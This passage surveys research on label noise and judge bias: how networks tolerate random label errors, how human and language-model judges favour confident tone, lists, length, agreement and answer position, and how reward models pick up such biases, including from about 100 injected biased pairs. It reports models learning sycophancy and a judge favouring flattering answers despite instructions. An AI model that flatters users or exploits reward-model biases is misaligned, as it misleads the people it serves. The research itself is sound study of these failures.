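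The network needed more data when more of the labels were random. With 10 random labels per clean one, it needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST. With 50, it needed about 10,000. Counting the random labels too, the training set grew from 22,000 to 510,000 labels, a factor of 23. Simple averaging would need nearly the same increase. The right answer's lead, as a share of all labels, shrinks from 1/11 to 1/51. The number of labels needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size, which gives a factor of 21.5. The same inverse-square law is why weak biases took so many labels to learn in the earlier calculations.

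The phrase "ignoring noise" is slightly misleading. The networks tolerated random errors because enough other labels outweighed them. In a dataset of fixed size, a random error that replaces a correct label also removes information. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples does more harm than adding wrong ones.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, show why the best answer can survive so much noise. Suppose there are K classes, and that a label is wrong with probability α, with all wrong classes equally likely. If the true probability of class k for some input is p, the probability of seeing label k is

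q = α/(K − 1) + (1 − α − α/(K − 1)) · p

As long as α is below (K − 1)/K, the factor in front of p is positive, so the class with the highest p also has the highest q. With unlimited data, a learner that estimates the noisy probabilities accurately therefore gives the same answers as one trained on clean labels. The limit is 90% wrong labels for ten classes and 50% for two. In experiments with MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy fell very slowly until the noise came near the limit.

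Random label errors preserve the order of the class probabilities but move them closer together. With two classes and 30% of labels flipped, a true probability of 95% becomes 68%. In the Bradley–Terry formula, that would shrink the score gap between two answers from about 3 points to about 0.75. Test accuracy doesn't measure this because it depends only on which class is ranked first.

### Errors that depend on the class, and errors that depend on the image

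Real mistakes are seldom spread evenly over the wrong answers. Rolnick and colleagues therefore ran a second test on MNIST with uneven noise, using 20 noisy labels per clean one. If the noise were even, the right label would make up about 3 in 21 of a digit's labels and each wrong one about 2 in 21. They raised the share of one wrong label in steps until it was as common as the right one. This label was the digit that networks most often confuse with the true one in one version, the digit they least often confuse with it in another, and a random wrong digit in a third.

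In all three versions, accuracy stayed close to what it was under even noise until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one. The noise in this test depended only on the true digit. If the most common wrong label for a four was "9", every four was equally likely to get it, however the digit was written. "4" remained the most probable label for each image, so a network that learned the labels perfectly would still answer correctly. The result therefore does not show that networks also resist systematic errors.

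A network can learn label errors that are tied to something visible in the image. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 fours have a closed top, and that raters label 80% of those "9" and make no other mistakes. Then 160 labels are wrong, and 84% of all fours still have the right label. If the same 160 errors were scattered at random over all the fours, "4" would be the most common label for every kind of four, and a good network would get them all right. But when the errors are concentrated on closed fours, the most common label for a closed four is "9". A network that can distinguish closed fours from the others will label all 200 of them "9", making 40 more mistakes than the raters did.

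The overall error rate is the same in both cases, so a developer can't use it to predict which will happen. The outcome depends on whether the right answer remains the most common label within each group of inputs that the learner can tell apart. An evaluator who prefers long answers violates this condition for a recognisable group of comparisons, those where the better answer is much shorter.

Priebe and colleagues' analysis also marks the limits of the robustness results. When two classes have different error rates, α and β, and the learner doesn't know them, they give a factor by which the error can exceed the best achievable:

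1 + 2|α − β| / (1 − 2 max(α, β))

With rates of 10% and 30%, the factor is 2. The extra error comes from inputs that are ambiguous even with clean labels, where unequal noise can change which label is more likely. Most handwritten digits have one nearly certain answer, so the error is almost zero and doubling it does little harm. That helps explain why their own networks stayed accurate when each digit was sometimes labelled as the next one up, until nearly half of the labels were wrong. They leave noise that depends on the individual input to future work.

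In another of Rolnick and colleagues' experiments, which comes closer to this kind of noise, the wrongly labelled examples looked different from the correctly labelled ones. When the noisy examples were photographs from a related collection, CIFAR-100, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell about half as much as with mislabelled CIFAR-10 images. When they were images of random pixels, accuracy hardly fell, however many there were. This is probably because the network could recognise the odd images and confine what it learned from them to images of that kind.

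The labels on those images were still random, so the network had no rule to learn from them. If every image of random pixels had been labeled "frog", a network would presumably have learned to label static "frog", and a test on ordinary photographs would not have revealed this. Length, however, is present in every comparison of answers, including those a trained model will face later, so a learned rule about length can affect any of them.

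The coloured-digit experiment by Marty and colleagues is the closest direct evidence that networks learn an easily seen bias early. But it varied the amount of data rather than the length of training, and colour was a coincidental clue to the label, not a cause of labelling mistakes.

### Training time and model size

Networks often learn the pattern in noisy labels before they memorise the exceptions. Marty and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Arpit and colleagues as part of the evidence that a preference for simple functions favours finding patterns over memorising. Priebe and colleagues quote a later observation by Liu and colleagues that correctly labelled examples dominate the early steps of training, and wrongly labelled ones dominate later.

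In each training step, gradient descent computes how each label in a small batch would change the parameters and adds up the changes. The changes from correct labels on similar images point in similar directions, while those from random labels roughly cancel. Rolnick and colleagues used batches of 128 labels. With 100 random labels per clean one, only one or two labels in each batch are certain to be right, so the remaining signal is small and unsteady. They found that larger batches can partly compensate, and that smaller steps generally work better on noisier data. Once the network has fitted the shared pattern, the correct labels change the parameters little, and the remaining training error comes mostly from the wrong labels.

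Early stopping uses this order by ending training before the network has memorised much. Priebe and colleagues discuss a theorem by Li and colleagues, which shows that early stopping protects a network with one hidden layer against a limited amount of noise. The guarantee covers error rates up to 1/(4(K − 1)) for K classes, or 2.8% for ten classes. The convolutional networks in Priebe and colleagues' experiments tolerated far more, so the bound seems very conservative. Their claim that no special treatment is necessary relies, for networks with more parameters than labels, on proofs that assume a suitable starting point, step size and number of training steps.

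Making only one pass over the data should have a similar effect, because the network trains on each label once and can't fit the exceptions through repetition. A single large training step on an exception may still have some lasting effect.

There is no obvious reason why either method would work against a systematic error. If raters favour long answers, their mistaken labels all push the network towards rewarding length, and the resulting changes add up just as the changes from correct labels do. Stopping early would then remove the random errors and leave the bias in place. If the network takes longer to learn quality than length, stopping early could even mean that it learns little besides the bias.

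The order of learning can also vary. Musat describes "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training data and finds the general rule only much later, after more training with weight decay but no new examples. Researchers have seen this in small artificial tasks, such as addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. In such a case, early stopping would keep the memorised answers and miss the rule.

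Rolnick and colleagues found that larger networks tolerated random label errors better than smaller ones, even though they have more room to learn exceptions. With 100 random labels per clean one on MNIST, the simplest network, a perceptron with no hidden layers, fell to about 40% accuracy, while a four-layer convolutional network reached 91%. On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer residual network lost accuracy more slowly than smaller networks. The networks differed in more than size, since convolutional networks are also better suited to images.

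Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a more general pattern, called double descent. As a model grows, its error on new data first falls, then rises until the model is just large enough to fit every training label, and then falls again. Near that threshold, there is almost only one way for the model to fit the exceptions. A much larger model can fit all the labels with many different functions, so its preference for some functions over others affects which one it learns. This flexibility lets the larger model limit the damage from random errors, but it doesn't lead the model to reject a bias that makes the labels easier to predict.

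## Which errors of human and AI judges follow simple rules?

A network can learn a bias from its labels only if the judges had it. Researchers have looked for such biases in the judges by changing one property of an answer to see whether the verdict changes, or by collecting many verdicts and working out which properties the winning answers share. Some of the errors they found can be described in half a sentence, while others would take pages, though they recur just as regularly.

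### Confident wording, length and layout

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the tone of a language model's answers by instructing it to be authoritative and persuasive in some and cautious and uncertain in others. Crowdworkers who could not see these instructions marked each answer for factual errors, and were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. Hosking and colleagues then checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error.

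| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the highest error rate in the assertive answers, where the crowdworkers found the lowest. The crowdworkers' rate was more than half the researchers' for cautious answers, but less than a tenth for assertive ones. Because there were five kinds of instruction, each of the researchers' rates probably comes from about 60 answers. The exact ratios are therefore uncertain, but the gap for assertive answers is far too large to be chance.

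A separate group of crowdworkers rated the answers for overall quality. These ratings rose with length until the answers began to repeat themselves.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied layout in existing preference labels. They trained a small network to find recurring differences between the two answers in a pair and had a language model describe each difference in words. They then used a regression to estimate how each difference affected the choice between answers of equal length. The effect is the chance that an answer wins when it has the feature, minus the chance that it wins when the other answer has it. In Chatbot Arena, where the public compares chatbots, headings, lists and bold type had an effect of +19 points, which corresponds to winning about 60% of the time. In Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries, writing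 in paragraphs instead of bullet points had an effect of −48 points.

A regression like this can't separate the effect of the list format from the effect of the list's content. To separate them, Bharadwaj and colleagues used matched pairs. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, such as length or jargon, and then rewrote the result to remove that feature. People compared the two rewritten versions, so any side effects of rewriting were present in both. Across five features, people on average slightly disliked the exaggerated version (a correlation of −0.12). List formatting seems to have been an exception, since people mostly preferred the lists even though the content was meant to be the same.

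People favour long answers in ordinary data, but the matched pairs give little evidence that they like padding. There is stronger evidence that they like lists and trust a confident tone.

### Agreement with the person asking

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked which features of an answer predict crowdworkers' choices. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a set of preference labels published by the AI company Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted the Bradley–Terry formula, with each answer's score as a weighted sum of these features. With the other features equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs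 was consistently among the strongest predictors, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

Agreeing with a user who is right is not an error, however. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. This grader matched human verdicts on about 92% of test items. In HH-RLHF the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. It also depended on the kind of claim:

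| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Only the last row is clearly about errors. On those claims, Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured disagreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the difference has to do with the task. Chatbot Arena's voters may pick the answer they personally like, while Community Alignment's raters may have thought more about values.

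These figures weaken the common claim that people simply reward flattery. But the labels can still teach a model to flatter, because "agree with the user" is a shorter rule than "agree with the user if the claim is valid", and in HH-RLHF the shorter rule works most of the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly argue that a dataset with many valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement itself is good.

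The earlier accounting gives a rough idea of how many labels this takes. Suppose the learner already has a concept of agreement, so that the short rule takes 20 bits to state. Among HH-RLHF pairs in which one answer is more agreeable, that answer wins 59% of the time, and the rule saves as many bits as it takes to state after about 1,500 comparisons. In Community Alignment, the more agreeable answer wins 52.5% of the time, and the rule needs about 37,000 comparisons, slightly more than the 33,000 that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed.

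### Language-model judges and the order of the answers

The cleanest test of a judge is to swap the order of the two answers, since this changes nothing about either of them. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, did this with 21 language models on MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot answers compared by human experts. Each answer appears once in each position, so a judge without a position bias should choose the first position exactly half the time. The departure from one half ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Leaving ties aside, Qwen 3 8B chose one position 69% of the time, so it must have chosen that position in both orders for at least 38% of the pairs. Newer and larger models usually did better, though GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, had a departure of 0.083.

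Two of the judges with a large position bias, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also gave almost the same verdicts when asked again. Repeating the question would make such a judge look reliable but would not correct its bias.

But Norman and colleagues' figure is a net one, in which a preference for the first answer on some pairs cancels a preference for the second on others. *BayesJudge* (2026) gives the two separately for three judges of text summaries, counting only comparisons in which the swap affected the verdict:

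| Judge | Comparisons affected | Chose the first both times | Chose the second both times | Neither pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

If a judge sees two similar answers in both orders and is only unsure which is better, it should choose the first position both times about as often as it chooses the second position both times. DeepSeek's errors are fairly close to this even split. Almost all of Claude Haiku's errors follow the rule "the second answer wins".

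The same model can behave differently on other material. On MT-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a departure of 0.041 and GPT-4o-mini one of 0.047. But on one set of long texts in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini stuck to the same position for 78.7% of the pairs, possibly because position decides the verdict when the judge sees little difference between the answers. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight language models compare chatbot answers containing advertisements. Swapping the order produced inconsistent verdicts 31.4% of the time on average, and 24.4% for the best judge. Those figures include random variation as well as bias.

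Although a position bias follows a very short rule, a reward model may be unable to learn it, because it scores one answer at a time and the order isn't part of its input. If a developer shuffles the order of every pair, a judge's preference for the second position is unrelated to the content of the answers, so it is random noise to the reward model. The bias becomes systematic again if position correlates with some property of the answers. RewardBench, a widely used test of judges, originally listed every correct answer first, so a judge that always chose the first answer would have got a perfect score. Norman and colleagues had to randomise the order before using it.

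### Padding, flattery and a judge's own answers

Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for longer answers, whereas studies from 2023 had reported large effects. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was about 0.01 or less. However, Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers, where length and quality vary together. A judge that prefers longer answers could still show no correlation if the longer answers happened to be worse.

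Bharadwaj and colleagues gave their matched pairs to three language models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models' choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness. A vague answer makes many claims with little content, such as that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being". A specific answer would explain that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes. The models chose the flattering version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. GPT-4o was a judge in both studies, so progress in the models can't fully explain why only one study found a length bias. The matched pairs are better evidence of what a judge does when only the padding changes, though they cover only 100 questions per feature.

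Earlier studies also report that language models favour their own output, but this preference is hard to separate from other causes. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini compared two answers to each of 29 questions, and answer A won on 21 of them. Yagubyan attributes this to a preference for whichever answer comes first. But he also describes the order as random in every trial, so "A" may refer to one particular answer rather than a position. The answers came from GPT-4o-mini itself and from GPT-4o, so the result could reflect position, quality or a preference for the judge's own style. To isolate a preference for the judge's own style, a study would have to swap the order and measure independently which answer was better.

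### How few features predict the labels?

If a short list of features predicts judges' choices about as well as a large network does, much of what the network can learn from the labels has a short description. In Sharma and colleagues' regression, 23 features predicted 71.3% of choices in new pairs of responses. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, reached about 72%. If each of the 23 weights takes ten bits to state, the rule takes 230 bits, and using it to encode the labels saves more than that after about 1,700 labels.

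Movva and colleagues found a larger gap. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, their readable features averaged 0.672 over seven datasets, and a reward model averaged 0.766. The features therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing, with an average of only four active in each pair. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which applies a similar method to six datasets, attributes much of the signal to 5 to 10 concepts.

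*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) explicitly treats the question as a compression task. The method extracts a short list of written principles from a set of labels, then tests how accurately a language model reconstructs the labels from the list. This resembles the sender-and-receiver game described earlier, with the language model as a receiver with a great deal of prior knowledge.

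That prior knowledge also explains part of the difference between the 23 features and the four. Sharma and colleagues' features included "truthful" and "relevant". Each is a single word, but judging which answer is more truthful takes a model like GPT-4. Movva and colleagues derived their features from a much cruder numerical summary of each text. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because such a summary is unlikely to capture correctness.

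A more serious limitation is that both studies predict choices, and most choices may be right. A short list containing "truthful" and "well written" can predict labels well because it describes good answers. The regressions show that raters' standards are fairly compact, and that a few entries on the list, such as agreement and an authoritative tone, look like sources of error. They don't measure how much of the raters' error those entries account for.

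The lists also vary between groups of raters. Flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but count against it in HH-RLHF. A learner trained on a mixture of these datasets would need a longer rule that depends on the source. If it can't identify the source, it will learn an average that describes none of the groups well.

### How much disagreement is random?

For language models, researchers can measure the random part by asking the same question again. Yagubyan asked two OpenAI models to compare each of his 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for that pair. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but for 8 of the 29 pairs the rate was above 20%. Random errors therefore seem to concentrate on close decisions. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, so the average would probably be lower on ordinary data. If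 he shuffled the order of the answers between trials, position bias would also cause some of these minority verdicts. It took an average of 11 trials for the majority to have a 95% chance of matching the 50-trial verdict.

Human raters disagree because of both slips and differences in taste. In Hosking and colleagues' study, raters agreed much more about whether an answer refused the request (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about whether it contained a factual error (0.64), which takes more work to check.

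Movva and colleagues followed individual raters in Community Alignment to look for stable differences in taste. Raters differed most in whether they preferred paragraphs or bullet points. Most preferred bullet points, but the researchers estimate that 18% consistently preferred paragraphs. Preferences about the next most divisive feature varied only about half as much between raters. Some preferences also varied with a rater's country, gender or politics.

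However, using 16 of a rater's conversations to learn how much that person liked paragraphs improved the model's prediction score by only about 0.01 on the scale from 0.5 to 1. This does not show that the remaining disagreement is random, because a liking for paragraphs is only one part of a rater's taste. To find out, researchers would need to ask the same people about the same pairs a second time, as Yagubyan did with language models.

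If the data doesn't record who gave each label, a learner can't distinguish differences in taste from mistakes, so the labels from the 18% who like paragraphs look like random error.

### When a preference counts as an error

However, raters may be right to prefer long or well-structured answers. A longer answer often covers more of the question, and a numbered list can make instructions easier to follow.

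Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give a definition that makes the dispute more precise. They call a feature spurious if the expected true quality of an answer doesn't depend on it once the prompt and all the other features are fixed. In symbols, for feature i,

E[true quality | prompt, all features except i] does not depend on feature i.

A judge who rewards a spurious feature makes a systematic error. To establish this, researchers have to show that the feature changes the verdict when everything else is fixed, and that it does not change the quality. They can use matched pairs to show the effect on the verdict, but to show that quality is unchanged they need a standard independent of the preference labels. Lamparth and colleagues explain that many different reward functions fit the same labels, so it may be impossible to tell a spurious feature from one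 that matters using the labels alone.

The order swaps meet both conditions automatically, because coming second doesn't make an answer better. In Hosking and colleagues' study, the outside standard is the researchers' own fact-checking, although the assertive answers also differed in content. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, it is the validity of the user's claim. The regressions on layout have no outside standard, so even with matched pairs, a preference for lists could reflect a real advantage in readability. Testing how well people understand or remember the two versions would help settle this, but asking more people which one they prefer would not.

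How much people prefer longer answers depends heavily on what a study holds fixed. An extra paragraph with a useful warning makes an answer both longer and better. When answers have the same useful content, they differ in length only by padding, which people don't seem to like much. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their definition will often classify length as relevant because useful content adds length. The definition also applies only to a particular collection of prompts and answers, so a feature unrelated to quality in one collection may matter in another.

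A learner can acquire a false rule from raters who made no mistakes. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability scored −34 points. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions and that the raters were not hostile to the environment. The raters were right to mark down irrelevant passages, but their labels also fit the short rule "answers about sustainability lose", which would be wrong for a question about sustainability.

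### Errors that take a long time to state

Tone explains only part of what Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed. When the model had no instruction about tone, the researchers found factual errors in 20.3% of answers and the crowdworkers in 4.3%. An assertive tone widened this gap from 16 percentage points to 22. No short list would cover the facts that the crowdworkers failed to check.

Sharma and colleagues tested this kind of error with 266 common misconceptions, which they sorted into eight levels of difficulty. Crowdworkers without internet access chose between an answer that corrected the misconception and a persuasive one that agreed with it. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably at the harder levels. The easiest level included the claim that celery juice cures autoimmune disorders, and a harder level included the claim that all continuous functions are differentiable.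 The errors are regular, because people who don't know the relevant mathematics will probably be fooled by the second claim again. The rule "raters miss hard errors" is also short, but a learner can't use it to predict a label without knowing which errors are hard for these raters, and that depends on what they know about calculus, nutrition and every other subject that comes up.

Language-model judges make similar errors when an answer contains a subtle bug or a faulty step in a proof. On JudgeBench, which includes mathematics and coding problems with objectively correct answers, the judges Norman and colleagues tested agreed with the correct label 64.5% to 96.4% of the time. A full description of the weakest judge's mistakes would have to cover everything it can't work out.

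Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, which removed many of the cases in which such mistakes occur. Their compact lists are therefore more informative about style and taste than about technical work.

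## Do reward models learn these biases from preference labels?

The labels that train a reward model record which answer a rater chose, but not why. The Bradley–Terry formula turns these choices into scores, and we can use simple arithmetic to work out how randomly flipped labels and a consistent bias each change the scores.

### Flips shrink the gaps between scores, while a bias can reverse them

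Suppose that raters would choose answer A over answer B with probability p, and that accidents flip a fraction e of the labels. A label then favours A if the rater chose A and the label survived, or if the rater chose B and the label flipped. Adding the two gives

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p.

With a flip rate of e = 0.2, a probability of 80% becomes 68%, and the fitted gap between the scores shrinks from 1.39 points to 0.75. A still scores higher, as it does at any flip rate below one half. Larger gaps shrink more. For example, a probability of 99% becomes 79.4%, which reduces the gap from 4.60 points to 1.35.

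Because the gaps shrink unevenly, they no longer add up. If A leads B by 1.39 points and B leads C by 1.39, then A leads C by 2.77. After the flips, the labels for the two neighbouring pairs imply leads of 0.75 each, or 1.51 in total, but the labels for A against C imply only 1.18. No three scores fit all of these labels, so training can only fit them approximately, although the ranking can stay the same. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that the ranking is what a reward model needs to get right, because its purpose is to identify the better answer.

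A bias can change as many labels as random flips do, but with a different result. In an invented example, raters choose the better answer 80% of the time when they judge, but in 40% of comparisons they pick the longer answer without judging. This shortcut changes 32% of the labels from right to wrong when the better answer is shorter, and 8% from wrong to right when it is longer. Since the better answer is longer in half of the pairs, the shortcut changes 20% of the labels overall, the same as the random flips.

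| Errors in the labels | Better answer is longer | Better answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% choose it (lead of 1.39) | 80% choose it (lead of 1.39) |
| 20% flipped at random | 68% (lead of 0.75) | 68% (lead of 0.75) |
| Length decides 40% of choices | 88% (lead of 1.99) | 48% (deficit of 0.08) |

In both lower rows, 68% of all labels favour the better answer. But the scores fitted to the last row give about 0.96 points for quality and 1.04 for length, so the worse answer scores higher whenever it is longer.

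This happens only if the reward model has information about length. Without it, the model can't separate the two columns and learns the average, 68%, just as it would from random flips. Similarly, *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) argues that a reward model that scores answers on a fixed list of readable criteria is less able to learn a bias that depends on something missing from the list. An ordinary reward model reads the whole answer, so it has access to length, layout and tone.

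Sun and colleagues also point out that each answer usually appears in only one comparison, so a reward model can't average several verdicts on the same answer. It has to pool verdicts on answers with similar features. Pooling averages out random errors, but it also extends a length bonus learned from some answers to all the others.

### Training on randomly corrupted labels

Raters for the HelpSteer2 dataset compared answers on a seven-point scale from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced a quarter, half, three quarters or all of these labels with random points on the scale. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each version and tested the models on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two standard sets of answer pairs in which the better answer is known.

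Fewer preferences are reversed than the corruption rates suggest. A random draw from seven levels reverses the stated preference only three times in seven, so replacing half of the labels reverses about 21% of them.

| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
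| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Accuracy falls slowly until no real labels remain, much as it did for the image networks described earlier. Random errors still do harm. Afsharrad and colleagues kept the dataset size fixed, so each random label replaced a real one. In a simulation with small networks and an artificial reward function, *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also reports that more label corruption led to worse choices on clean test data.

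More comparisons can make up for some of the random noise in preference labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a test with 300,000 labels drawn from Bradley–Terry probabilities, in which 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. The scaling trend persisted, though the fit was slightly looser. The paper suggests that more samples are needed for the noise to average out.

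Afsharrad and colleagues also tested what they call "systematic shift noise", which moved labels one level up or down. Accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, even when they shifted every label. These shifts are better described as small random errors. Each was equally likely to go up or down, whatever the answers contained, so the noise favoured no kind of answer. It also never reversed a preference, since a label of +1 became either +2 or a tie. The test therefore shows that reward models tolerate small random errors well, but not that they resist systematic errors in the sense used here.

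The same runs suggest that the reward model did not memorise the wrong labels. As the shifts became more common, the model fitted its training labels less closely, while its accuracy on clean validation labels hardly changed. A model that had memorised the shifted labels would have fitted them well. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) claims that reward models tend to memorise erroneous patterns in noisy data, and that real disagreement is concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts. Both can be true if the errors in real datasets are more patterned than the errors in these experiments.

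### A hundred biased pairs

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested how many biased labels it takes to give a reward model a bias. They started with up to 71,600 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons labelled by GPT-4, and deleted every example that contained bold type or lists. They then added a few pairs in which only one answer used one of these formats and the answers were otherwise identical, and labelled the formatted answer as better. They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 new pairs of the same kind. A model with no preference would choose the formatted answer half the time.

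| Biased pairs added | Chose the list | Chose bold type |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | not reported |

The smallest addition, about 100 pairs at most, moved the preference for lists by 20 percentage points. Adding ten times as many pairs moved it by only eight more.

Description length helps explain why so few pairs were enough. The rule "the list wins" held for every pair it applied to, so it saved a full bit each time. If the rule takes 20 bits to state, it saves that many after 20 pairs. The length rule discussed earlier needed 690 pairs because it was right only 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues had also removed all the examples that might have contradicted the new pairs. In ordinary data, some lists lose, so a bias would take more labels to establish.

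*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes adding the phrase "Yes, you are right." to a share of the training answers, 40% in one example, so that it became a strong but unreliable clue to the label. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model was generally less accurate than the alternatives tested, particularly when the phrase was common. In *From Constitutions to Control*, a language model labeled the data by following a written constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy. The reward model fitted to those labels still gave sycophancy a positive weight, which is directly visible because the model's criteria are readable. The language model evidently favored sycophantic answers despite the instruction, and the reward model learned only from its choices.

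Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, tested methods designed for random flips on labels with a length bias. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model. In one dataset 30% of the labels favoured much longer answers, and in another 50% did. At 30%, plain DPO produced answers averaging 407 tokens (word fragments), while two variants designed for flips, rDPO and cDPO, averaged 450 and 366. The formula for flips suggests why they differ, given that neither variant distinguishes length from quality. rDPO stretches the shrunken gaps back to their original size, which also stretches any gap due to length, whereas cDPO treats every label as less certain, which shrinks all the gaps.

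### The same error rate with different errors

The most direct test would put random errors into one copy of a dataset and an equal number of rule-based errors into another, train the same reward model on each, and compare the results. A search found no such experiment with a language reward model, though one may exist. Zhang and colleagues did not test random flips, but found that a clear preference for lists appeared when biased pairs made up 0.14% of the data. Afsharrad and colleagues did not test errors that favoured a feature, but found that randomly reversing 11% of preferences lowered accuracy by at most about four points. This suggests that rule-based errors have a larger effect, although the two studies used different data and measured different things.

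The closest test is in simulated robot control. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) had a program label which of two short stretches of a robot's movement was better, then flipped 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels. They flipped labels uniformly at random in one condition and on particular pairs in others, such as pairs with similar movements or those where the reward model was least certain. They then measured how well the robot eventually performed.

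The results were mixed. With 30% of the verdicts flipped, a simulated running robot scored 473 when the flips were spread uniformly, but 182 when the flipped verdicts were those about which the model was least certain. For a walking robot, the same change raised the score from 363 to 498. Each score is an average of five runs, which varied widely. Most of these tests used a training method that tries to detect and correct wrong labels, so they partly measure how easy the errors are to detect.

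Preference labels with the same error rate can have very different effects on learning. A small vision-language model compared images of a robot balancing a pole and chose the wrong one 45.8% of the time, yet the robot learned fairly well from its labels, scoring −201. When correct labels were flipped at the same rate regardless of the images, the robot scored −2,237. Li and colleagues found that most of the model's mistakes involved nearly identical images, where choosing the wrong one does little harm.

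These errors are regular because they depend on features of the pair, but the features determine where the mistakes occur, not which side they favour. A judge that makes mistakes on close pairs doesn't push the scores towards any feature. The experiment therefore shows that regular errors can be more or less harmful than random ones, but it doesn't test errors that reward length or agreement.

### What trained reward models prefer

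Injected biases show what reward models can learn. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested what reward models do learn from ordinary labels by giving four of them the same matched pairs they had given to people and language-model judges. One version in each pair exaggerates length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. The reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the Skywork collection, which combines several sets of preference labels.

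Bharadwaj and colleagues first looked for skews in 2,500 of the training comparisons. When only one answer used a list, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it won 54.4%.

On the matched pairs, the reward models' choices differed from those of the human majority 39.4% of the time on average. The size of the disagreement depended on the feature:

- **Lists:** the models chose the list version almost 90% of the time, about as often as people did.
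- **Length:** they chose the padded version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people.
- **Jargon:** they chose it 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people.
- **Vagueness:** they chose the vague version about 61% of the time, far more often than people did.
- **Agreement:** they chose the flattering version slightly less often than people, who were evenly split.

The models disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs. Given how often each chose jargon, they would have disagreed on about 49% if their choices had been unrelated. So the models were no more likely to accept jargon when people did than when people didn't.

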